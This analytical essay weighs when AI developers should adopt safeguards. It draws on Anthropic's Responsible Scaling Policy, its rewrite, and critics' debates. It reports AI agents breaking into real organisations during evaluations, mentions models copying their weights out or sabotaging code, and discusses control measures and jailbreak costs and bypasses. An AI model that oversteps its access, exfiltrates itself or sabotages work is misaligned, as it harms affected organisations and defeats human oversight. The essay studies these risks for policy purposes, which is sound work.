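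Another difficulty in applying maximin to safeguards is that it takes no account of probability, so making a catastrophe less likely counts for nothing. If a determined attacker could still get past the classifiers, the worst case is 100,000 deaths with or without them, and under strict maximin the developer should save its $48 million. Only withholding the model would remove the worst case, and even then the attacker might use someone else's model. Maximin is therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a model than to choosing between safeguards.

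Sunstein prefers a break-even calculation where experts can at least agree on a range. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing the probabilities. The invented model's range is too wide to support such a decision. But research showing that its risk was above the break-even point of one in 30,000 would justify the classifiers.

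### The value of keeping a choice open

The prospect of such research can itself justify a precaution. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, which it could never take back. Publication would bring users $100 million in benefits a year for ten years. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publication would eventually cause $10 billion in harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $500 million, which is $1 billion in benefits minus $500 million in expected harm. Never publishing is worth nothing, so if those were the only options, the developer should publish.

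Suppose that a year-long laboratory trial would reveal whether the model is dangerous. If the developer waits, it loses a year of benefits but publishes only if the model is harmless. The expected value of waiting is 95% of $900 million, or $855 million. Keeping the weights private for a year is therefore better than publishing them now, even though publishing them now is better than keeping them private forever. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It is greatest when the harm is irreversible, the precaution is reversible and good information is expected.

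Waiting would still be worth $628 million if the trial caught only half of dangerous models. But if the developer waited a year without running a trial and then published, that would be worth only $400 million, less than publishing immediately.

The same reasoning can favour waiting before adopting a safeguard if the money spent on it can't be recovered. Suppose a secure computing facility costs $300 million, and there is again a 5% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, operating without the facility would cause $2 billion in harm a year for ten years. The facility would prevent an expected $1 billion in harm, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test. But if a trial will show in a year whether the model is dangerous, waiting costs only $115 million on average: $100 million in expected harm during that year, plus a 5% chance of having to pay the $300 million. The developer should wait,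 unless a year without the facility would cause more than $285 million in expected harm.

So the same uncertainty can be a reason both to switch on classifiers now and to postpone a new facility. A developer can stop paying for classifiers when better evidence arrives, but it can't recover money spent on a building or months lost to a delayed release.

These calculations are hard to make in practice. Until 2023, US government guidance suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, while warning that delay has costs too. Sunstein points out that an agency that lacks the data to decide will usually also lack the data to calculate the costs of delay. Waiting helps only if somebody is collecting the evidence. A developer that waits for a laboratory trial of 2026 models but doesn't fund one may only be losing time.

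### Acting before the evidence

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), safety researchers at Google DeepMind, argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers can't wait for clear evidence of dangerous abilities before researching and preparing safeguards against the worst harms. They call this the "evidence dilemma". With most products, a company can watch for harm and then fix the cause, but it can't do that if the first clear case might kill thousands of people. Shah and colleagues also think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers could put in place quickly.

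They don't conclude that every model needs heavy safeguards. They leave the more speculative risks to future research and introduce safeguards against misuse only if tests show that the model has the dangerous ability. The developer uses forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold to decide when to start preparing. The evidence dilemma is therefore a strong argument for building safeguards early but a weaker one for running them on a model that tests show to be harmless. It doesn't settle what to do when tests can't establish whether a model is harmless.

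In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that restricting AI as a precaution is sometimes warranted. But they argue that precaution needs a stronger justification than other regulation, because it restricts people without clear evidence that the harm will occur, or will occur in the way the government predicts. The justification must be stronger still if a less restrictive alternative exists, such as investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend that policymakers make reducing uncertainty a central goal, and argue that drastic measures based on fears of uncontrollable superintelligent AI would make things worse.

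Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows which model is dangerous. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker whether the instructions came from a closed model, a stolen one or a textbook, and it doesn't require every AI developer to cooperate. But a country has to build resilience before an attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor must also prepare before there is evidence of the danger. Shah and colleagues support resilience too, for example by using AI to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure quickly. The two sides disagree mostly about how far governments should restrict developers and users in the meantime.

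Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest against withholding a model or pausing development for a long time. It is much weaker against Anthropic's latest classifiers, which restrict very little. It has also weakened in cybersecurity, where AI agents caused actual harm by breaking into real organisations in 2026. In biology, the case for restrictions still depends mainly on forecasts.

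## What does early adoption buy for later, more dangerous models?

Under cautious assumptions, classifiers on a low-risk model cost about $19 million a year more than they are worth, before counting what the developer gains for its later models. A later model that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $19 million a week. If early experience with classifiers spared that model a few weeks' delay, it would probably cover the shortfall, even though the delay would only have postponed some of the revenue.

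Early adoption could help developers prepare for later, more dangerous models. They could start slow projects early enough to finish them in time, and their staff could learn to run the safeguards. A public promise could get busy departments to cooperate, and regulators could gain a working example to copy.

### Lead time

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and AI models will gain a dangerous ability between 12 and 36 months from now, with every month equally likely. If a developer starts today, it finishes in month 18. The safeguard is late only if models gain the ability in the first six of those 24 months, a 25% chance. If the developer starts in a year, it finishes in month 30, and the chance of being late rises to 75%.

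| Time to build | Chance of being late if work starts today | If it starts in six months | If it starts in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 18 months | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 30 months | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Waiting a year also raises the average delay for the 18-month safeguard from about three weeks to nearly seven months. During that delay, the developer must either hold the model back or run it without the safeguard.

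Whether a project can wait depends on how long it takes and how much warning the developer will get. If tests give six months' warning of a dangerous ability, a developer can wait for that warning before starting a three-month project, but an 18-month project started then would finish a year after the ability arrives.

Strong security is the clearest example of a slow project. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, expects that the precautions for ASL-4 and ASL-5, the levels above ASL-3, could be extremely expensive and take a long time to put in place. He describes ASL-4 security as defence against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, and considers it roughly the most that Anthropic could manage without heavily disrupting its research and releases.

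In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training to finish work of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices. In the same essay he announced a delay of at least six weeks to the main training of the company's next model, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Amodei will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

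Anthropic had raised its standards, so the delay does not mean it had failed to meet the old ones. But if it had begun the same work a year earlier, it might not have needed to delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies.

Classifiers take much less time to develop, and Karnofsky describes the research behind Anthropic's as relatively quick. A dependable set of protections takes longer. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, attributes the strongest safeguards in its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) to more than a year of steady investment. A developer can therefore build a particular classifier fairly late, but has to start earlier on the team and systems that make it work.

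### Practice before the safeguards were needed

Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but after releasing it, Anthropic decided to put them on its next, most advanced model. Sonnet 3.7 had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross its threshold soon.

Anthropic did some of this practice on Sonnet 3.7 itself. It worked with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, to reward outsiders who could break the new classifiers on that model. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that work reliably across many dangerous questions. This and other testing exposed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic found ways to fix. Anthropic had therefore tested the classifiers against determined attackers before using them on Claude Opus 4, without imposing them on ordinary users of Sonnet 3.7.

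### Pressure inside the company

Karnofsky says the research behind these classifiers got priority largely because of the RSP. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop the idea of such policies, partly as a forcing function, a public goal that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. The plan relied on a company working hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard it had publicly linked to safety, so the promises did not have to be unbreakable.

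Researchers could build a classifier, but using it across the company depended on people with different managers, priorities and ideas about what was dangerous. The RSP made strong resistance to jailbreaks an official goal for all of them. A senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, took part in decisions that might affect that goal and met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, only some staff would have made this a priority, and the protections would have been weak.

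Karnofsky is describing a policy he helped to invent and run, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without one. Other companies provide a rough comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that two companies' models were well defended and two companies' were easy to break. All four companies appear in METR's comparison of published safety policies, so a written policy is not enough to ensure strong defenses. This fits Karnofsky's view that such policies work mainly through employees who take them seriously.

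A self-imposed deadline can also create pressure, even without a threat to stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match all the participants in its bug bounties combined. It was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bug bounties that ran from April to September. Anthropic judged its own success, so the result deserves some caution, but it finished almost three months early when it risked only embarrassment by missing the deadline.

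Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. A developer of low-risk models could use such a goal to build safeguards early without imposing them on its users.

### How much did the pressure achieve?

Karnofsky, who is unsure whether the whole effort was worthwhile, thinks the research itself was a good choice given how little time it took.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was more critical in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He estimated that anyone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, which would add little to the far longer project of building a biological weapon. He therefore thought it strange to count jailbreak resistance among the RSP's successes, though he added that he had spent only about five hours on the question and might be wrong.

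Others replied that his main example involved a chemical weapon, while Anthropic's classifiers at the time covered only biological ones. One of the people behind that example said their team later bypassed the biological protections too, in about 40 person-hours, and that the flaw had since been patched. Another commenter pointed out that an attacker has to send many suspicious questions while looking for a jailbreak, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

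Tests by specialists give figures close to Habryka's. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, but the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Xander Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team of testers, which Davies leads, took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

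FAR.AI used software to simulate a less skilled attacker. The software combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI then estimated how much it would cost to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a given field.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
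| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Habryka could still be right despite these results, because an expert can invent an attack the software lacks. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. But Anthropic's threshold concerns people with a basic technical background, most of whom are probably not skilled at jailbreaking. The classifiers may stop many of them while delaying a patient, skilled group by only a few days.

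Models also don't automatically become better protected as they become more capable. Davies found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains to engineering work. If a developer doesn't start that work until it has a dangerous model, that model's protections will probably be weak.

### An example that regulators can copy

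Karnofsky also hoped that companies' policies would serve as trials for regulation. He observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require something developers already do, because they care a great deal about whether a safeguard would slow the industry. A developer that runs classifiers on a low-risk model can show lawmakers how much computing power the classifiers use and how many harmless questions they block. If lawmakers wait to get those figures from the first dangerous model, any rule will come after that model's release.

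FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* proposes a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer's working defences already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test most closely.

So far the example has had a limited effect on law. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the most promising regulation largely required companies to have a safety policy and did not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards. Regulators would also struggle to tell whether a copied safeguard worked. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge these safeguards or compare them between models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released a method for rating the severity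 of jailbreaks, but Business Standard's *Explained* describes it as covering cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't provide the missing standard for biology.

Early adoption of a safety practice may lead other companies to copy it sooner. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the effect is usually good but worries that some candidates praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance.

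### Will the practice help against misaligned models?

Most of this experience concerns people who misuse models to make weapons, and it may be less useful against a model that pursues aims nobody intended. In *What’s up with “Responsible Scaling Policies”?*, a 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt said he was not very worried about the dangers that ASL-3 covers, and asked whether it was a mistake to group them with the risk of AI takeover. He also wondered whether the grouping might be useful because some safeguards would transfer from one to the other.

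The measures most likely to carry over to later models are those that work regardless of a model's goals. In the dialogue, Greenblatt called this approach "control". It means arranging safeguards so that someone would catch a model before it did serious damage, even if it tried to. He gave a 70% chance that developers could use control to reduce the risk from early, highly capable research models three- to fivefold, while making the models perhaps half as useful. He did not expect control to keep working as models became much more powerful.

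Limits on outgoing data, which help protect a model's weights from thieves, also obstruct a model that tries to copy itself out. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers both weight security and classifiers used for blocking in its section on misaligned models. But a classifier that recognises questions about viruses won't recognise an agent sabotaging a computer program. The developer would have to retrain it on different examples, though it could reuse the methods for building, attacking and repairing the classifier.

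Bowman's essay calls the time before AI can replace people in all remote jobs the "preparation" period, when developers must do most of the work to prepare for dangers that have not yet fully appeared. He wants safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it, and suggests testing them on deliberately misaligned models. He also recommends trying tests for the next safety level while they still seem premature, because developing a good test takes many attempts. He recommends substantial investment in protecting research secrets, "if only as practice", although this protection may not matter much until later.

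Anthropic's record suggests that practice with one kind of safeguard does little by itself to improve others. The company had run ASL-3 safeguards for almost a year when its models began breaking into real organisations during evaluations. Its experience with weapons classifiers had not made it careful enough about isolating agents. Karnofsky, too, expects the skills gained from early adoption to help mainly with future defences against misuse. A developer worried about misaligned agents should probably practise by isolating and monitoring the agents it already has.

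### When early work becomes obsolete

A safeguard that a developer builds early may be the wrong one by the time models are dangerous enough to need it. Anthropic's first classifiers were expensive to run, and a year later the company had a far cheaper version, so a competitor that waited could have skipped the first. Anthropic learned how to build the second version partly from attacks on the first, but it published what it learned, so others could benefit without repeating the work. These lessons are therefore a good reason for one company to start early, but a weaker reason for every company to do so.

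Suppose, in the earlier example, that there is a 40% chance the current design for the 18-month safeguard is wrong, and that the developer would find out only after a year and have to start again. A developer that starts now has a 75% chance of being on time if the design is right and a 25% chance if it is wrong, or 55% overall. One that waits a year has only a 25% chance, even if it then chooses the right design. Starting early may waste a year's spending, but it is still more likely to get the safeguard ready on time, as long as the developer can afford a second attempt.

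Waiting is more attractive if it makes the work faster. If better tools will cut the building time from 18 months to six, a developer that starts in a year will finish at the same time as one that starts now. This may already be happening in security. Claude is helping Anthropic write replacements for software from outside suppliers, and Amodei presents the company's 18,000 security issues as typical of what AI is now finding across the industry. A team searching by hand in 2024 would probably have taken far longer to find them. But better tools also help attackers, who may be ready sooner too.

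Bowman warns against writing the requirements in too much detail too early. A company that misjudges which work will matter most could commit itself to expensive tasks that do little for safety. It can reduce this risk by starting with work that many later safeguards will depend on, such as monitoring and control over who can access the weights.

### Rehearsing without enforcing

Safeguards take time to build, which is a reason to start early, and a public deadline can push developers to do so. Developers can start early, meet a deadline and get much of the practice in using safeguards without blocking low-risk models' answers. For practice, they can pay people to attack a test version, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7, or run a classifier on recorded conversations and count how many it would have refused.

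Only real use can fully show which customers will need exemptions, whether partners will run the classifiers correctly, and whether staff will start ignoring alarms after hundreds of false ones. Regulators may also trust figures from a working product more than those from a laboratory. To get this evidence, a developer has to enforce the safeguard, but it could do so for a few weeks or on a small share of traffic, and extend enforcement only if there is more to learn.

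## Can demanding too much too early reduce safety?

Unneeded safeguards waste money, and some people who work on AI safety think heavy requirements can also leave a developer less safe than lighter ones would. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which rewrote its RSP in February 2026 after almost two and a half years under the old design. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published the fullest argument for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was defending his employer's decision and his own work, but he was also criticising an approach he had helped to invent.

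### What Anthropic changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a mix of smaller promises, goals and reports.

| | Old RSP | RSP since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
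| Safeguards for more dangerous models to come | Anthropic would have them in place before it reached each level | Anthropic recommends them to the whole industry and promises only some of them itself |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause, with an exception for reckless competitors | Anthropic may pause but does not promise to |
| Reporting | Evidence that a model was below a threshold or had the matching safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models |
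| Plans for safety work | Prepare for the next level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that do not bind the company |

The exception in Anthropic's old policy grew over time. At first Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI notes that the second version extended the exception to cases where any rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and raises it if other companies raise theirs, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

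Anthropic kept all the safeguards it was already running. It promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, and judges that their cost was reasonable. It dropped promises about later models, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves from stealing the weights. According to GovAI, Anthropic also dropped its earliest threshold for automated research, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher. If a model had reached that threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level.

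Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still separates the company's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. AI now reaches the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation.

Anthropic said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Whether that happens depends on what competitors do.

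The rewrite is weak evidence against adopting heavy safeguards early, because Anthropic kept the safeguards it had turned on before it knew they were necessary. The promises it dropped were ones it could not see how to keep.

### Staff, security and goodwill

Karnofsky argues that the employees who care most about safety often do the work that a safety policy creates, so a requirement that takes a lot of work but has a modest benefit keeps them from more important things. His main example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is ASL-3 security. He worries that protecting the model weights crowded out ordinary improvements, though he doesn't claim to know that it did. He also credits the RSP with making Anthropic build up its security capacity more aggressively, which he thinks was good.

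The failures on Anthropic's contractor platforms and in its cybersecurity evaluations are consistent with his worry, since both were lapses in ordinary care at a company with more than 100 security controls. But nobody has shown that the people who built those controls would otherwise have checked the evaluation networks.

The argument also assumes that the supply of safety staff is fixed. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic recently moved employees to safety work in response to unauthorised behaviour by models being tested at four companies. A company can add safety staff if its leaders are worried enough. Safety projects compete for the same few people mainly when leaders won't do this, and a demanding public requirement is one way to persuade them.

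Habryka makes a similar complaint about the AI safety field as a whole. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he guessed that about 60% of its talent and funding had moved into testing models and designing conditional promises. He called this a huge waste and would have preferred people to argue for direct limits on AI development. Karnofsky replied that the interest in testing came before RSPs and had other uses, and that he had seen even less political appetite for slowing AI immediately. Neither offered a count to support his impression.

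Karnofsky also fears that demands which look unreasonable will turn people against safety policies in general. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic says that the political climate has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, but it doesn't attribute the shift to developers' safety rules. Much of the anger about the RSP has come from people who wanted Anthropic to keep the promises it later relaxed. Users might also resent a classifier that refuses their harmless questions, though Anthropic's latest version refuses very few.

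Safeguards would divert staff and annoy users even if the developer had never published a policy. The other harms Karnofsky describes depend much more on what a developer has promised.

### Following the letter of a rule

People who think a safeguard is unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Karnofsky gives no detailed example, but Anthropic's review of the first year of its RSP describes two small cases in which the wording and purpose conflicted, and staff got a better test by departing from the wording. The policy required tests every three months, and staff finished one round three days late because they were improving their methods for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Staff also replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although one reading of the policy required them to amend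 it first.

The same review also found shortcomings unrelated to excessive rigidity. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Omitting these can make a model look less capable than it is. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that Anthropic had promised, and the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. But because it had a specific written rule, it could check its work against that rule, and outsiders had a reason to expect an explanation.

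Lighter rules can also lead companies to comply only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that any requirement for risk reports could be made hard for a reluctant company to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, alongside the RSP it actually uses. Anthropic says it keeps legal obligations in separate documents so that the RSP can focus on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. A report costs far less than a secure computing facility, but a company can still write one that meets every formal requirement and tells readers very little. Companies gain more from complying only on paper when a requirement is expensive, and they are more likely to get away with it when compliance is hard to check.

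### A requirement narrowed days before it applied

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

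Anthropic called the revision minor. Greenblatt was not so sure, because the exclusion covered employees with any access to "systems that process model weights", which might mean a large share of the technical staff. If Anthropic's security could not stop those employees from stealing the weights, he doubted that it could stop organised criminals, who often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Under the old standard, staff could also judge the company's security simply by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves.

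Greenblatt says Anthropic argued that stealing a model's weights adds little to the danger from amateurs making weapons, and that the dangers of automating an entry-level researcher's work don't depend on theft. He disagreed with both points, arguing that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and let it spread to people who want weapons, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research.

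He also suspected that Anthropic had been violating its policy before it changed the footnote, since it would otherwise have had little reason to change it. He listed innocent explanations too. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep. His main complaint was that outsiders could not tell which explanation was true. He acknowledged that most other companies had worse policies and that Anthropic had made the change easy to find.

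Owen Cotton-Barratt, replying to Greenblatt on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly defended last-minute changes. If a company doesn't understand a risk when it writes its policy, it may learn more as the deadline approaches and reasonably decide that a lower standard is enough. Even a company with unbiased judgement would therefore sometimes make last-minute changes. Greenblatt answered that people need time to object before a weaker rule takes effect. Cotton-Barratt largely agreed and suggested that companies allow a public comment period, even a short one.

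If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not realistically have stopped skilled insiders in the time it had, the change looks less like a trick, but the original promise still looks unwise. On that view, Anthropic had set a standard it could not meet, and when the deadline came it had to delay the model or change the standard. The promise caused the harm to trust, while the amendment, as far as outsiders can tell, removed no security controls. But Greenblatt could criticise the change only because Anthropic had written the standard down.

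### Goals that nobody can reach

Karnofsky writes that when Anthropic's staff began preparing for the level after ASL-3, the earlier urgency had gone. Protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers seemed so far out of reach that the goal no longer helped them decide what to do next. They could either try long shots, which he calls "Hail Marys", or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

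Karnofsky traces this to how he and METR promoted such standards. They worked out what would make the risk low and left it to companies to object if a standard was out of reach. He already doubted that any company could protect its weights against states on a short timeline, but he thought it was still worth agreeing that such protection was desirable. He assumed that companies could revise their policies later and did not expect people to treat them as promises that were very hard to change.

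Habryka says he repeatedly told Anthropic employees that this level of security was unachievable, and that nearly all of them dismissed him. He also says that when he warned people outside the company that China would steal the weights of powerful American models, some replied that he must be wrong because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If his recollection is accurate, a promise Anthropic couldn't keep made a race with China look safer than it was.

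The Roadmap is supposed to fix this with goals that are ambitious but achievable. Early results are encouraging, since Anthropic was ahead of schedule in meeting its goal for finding jailbreaks. By April 2026, it had also met a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, and replaced it with more detailed goals for them. But launching a project is much easier than succeeding at one, and a company setting achievable goals for itself can pick things it would have done anyway. These results don't show whether the Roadmap will produce anything as demanding as ASL-3.

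### Pressure to find no danger

Karnofsky's strongest argument is that a company judging its own models is under pressure to find them safe if a finding of danger would ruin it. Under the old RSP, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have needed security that he thought it could not build without slowing down drastically, perhaps for years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but writes that he has "felt the pressure".

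An invented example shows how a heavier penalty can delay a safeguard. Suppose a company would lose $10 billion if its model were dangerous and it did nothing. If the company looks only at its own finances, it will declare the model dangerous when

*p* × $10 billion > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous and *C* is what the declaration would cost. For simplicity, assume that the required measures remove the danger completely.

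| What a declaration triggers | Cost to the company | Probability needed before it declares |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | $50 million | 0.5% |
| A delay of a few months | $1 billion | 10% |
| Years of restricted operation | $20 billion | None is high enough |

A company that puts the probability at 5% would switch on classifiers under the mildest rule and do nothing under the other two. If a declaration cost $20 billion, the company would have no financial reason to make it even if it were certain of the danger. An honest company will report what it finds whatever the cost, so the table shows the pressure on its staff, not necessarily what they do. That pressure is strongest when the evidence could support either conclusion.

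Anthropic's record under the old policy is consistent with this. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 without knowing whether Claude Opus 4 needed it, when the safeguards were ready and practical to use. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but admitted that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Uncertainty made the company more careful when the extra precautions were easy to take. It rewrote the policy before it had to make a similarly uncertain decision about the upper thresholds, so no case shows that the heavier requirements attached to them distorted a finding.

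That leaves Karnofsky's testimony. It is awkward for Anthropic, which makes it more believable, but it also supports the change he wanted.

The evidence since the rewrite is mixed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised two of its risk ratings, one of them retroactively. Neither change triggered a pause, and both might have been harder to make if they had. But METR found that the first Risk Report under the new policy did not adequately support its "very low" risk rating for automated research. Even when a higher rating doesn't trigger a pause, a company has other reasons to sound reassuring, such as customers and investors.

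Anthropic could instead have kept a penalty and let an outsider decide whether it applied. Karnofsky considers outside review promising but risky. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and the company would struggle to rebut an unreasonable verdict publicly without revealing that information. Few suitable organisations are free of ties to Anthropic's staff, who might also donate to them. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them, and that until then the company is assessing itself. GovAI's argument is more convincing, because the distortion Karnofsky describes requires both a severe penalty and a company that judges itself, so reducing either would help.

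### Crying wolf

The old RSP implied that Anthropic should pause when it could no longer show that its risks were acceptable. In the grey zone, that could happen years before anyone can show that the risks are high. Karnofsky expects that governments and rival companies would see a pause without visible danger as "crying wolf", conclude that Anthropic was deluded, and take its next warning less seriously. He also expects that rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit during the pause. He adds that a proposal to slow down is most credible when it comes from the leading company, so a company that has fallen behind may persuade fewer people.

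A developer that pauses whenever it sees a 10% chance of serious danger will find no danger nine times out of ten, even if its estimates are perfect. The pauses could still be worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile to evacuate a building for a possible bomb, but observers would see mostly false alarms.

GovAI takes a more favourable view of pausing, arguing that a costly pause would credibly signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and might have spurred governments and other companies to act. Before the summer of 2026 there was little evidence for either prediction, because Anthropic had not tried such a pause. The closest case was when Anthropic activated ASL-3, announcing heavy safeguards against a danger it has been unable to confirm. Some other companies adopted similar classifiers, and there is no obvious sign that Anthropic lost credibility. But Anthropic concedes that,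 because it was uncertain, it could make only a weak case for wider action. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found that more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

In the summer, it emerged that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations, and people took warnings more seriously. In the autumn, Amodei called for companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same access as employees. The companies' accord with the White House advocated similar steps. In late November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

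These events support Karnofsky's view that visible evidence matters, but they don't test an alarm in the grey zone, because everyone could see what had happened. They also show that the political climate he described in February could change within months. His objection is still strong against a long pause over an unproven biological danger, but it hardly applies to classifiers, because a developer can run those on a low-risk model without claiming that the model is dangerous.

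### Broken promises

Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) cites an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked a critic for failing to see that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger has since replied that he was describing the policy as it stood then, not claiming that it would never change.

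Others at the company concede more. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, wrote that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as much firmer than they were, and that this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. By his account, staff had wide access to discussions of something like the new policy from January 2025, so outsiders spent 13 months relying on a promise that Anthropic was already thinking of dropping.

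Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have kept the old policy just because it had promised to. Habryka calls it unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. Mowshowitz credits the company for abandoning the promise openly instead of quietly breaking it when it mattered. But they object that people chose jobs and gave support because of the promise, and that companies and governments will now find it harder to trust one another's commitments. They agree with Karnofsky that the RSP promised too much, but they want Anthropic to face consequences for that.

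### Flexibility to do nothing

The new policy lets Anthropic respond to what it learns, but it also lets Anthropic do very little. Karnofsky accepts that nothing in the text requires Anthropic to write good Risk Reports or Roadmaps. He expects outsiders to compare companies' actual reports, and embarrassment to supply most of the pressure that once came from the threat of a pause. Mowshowitz answers that public anger over broken promises was the enforcement mechanism, and that a company that states only intentions has much less to fear from it. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

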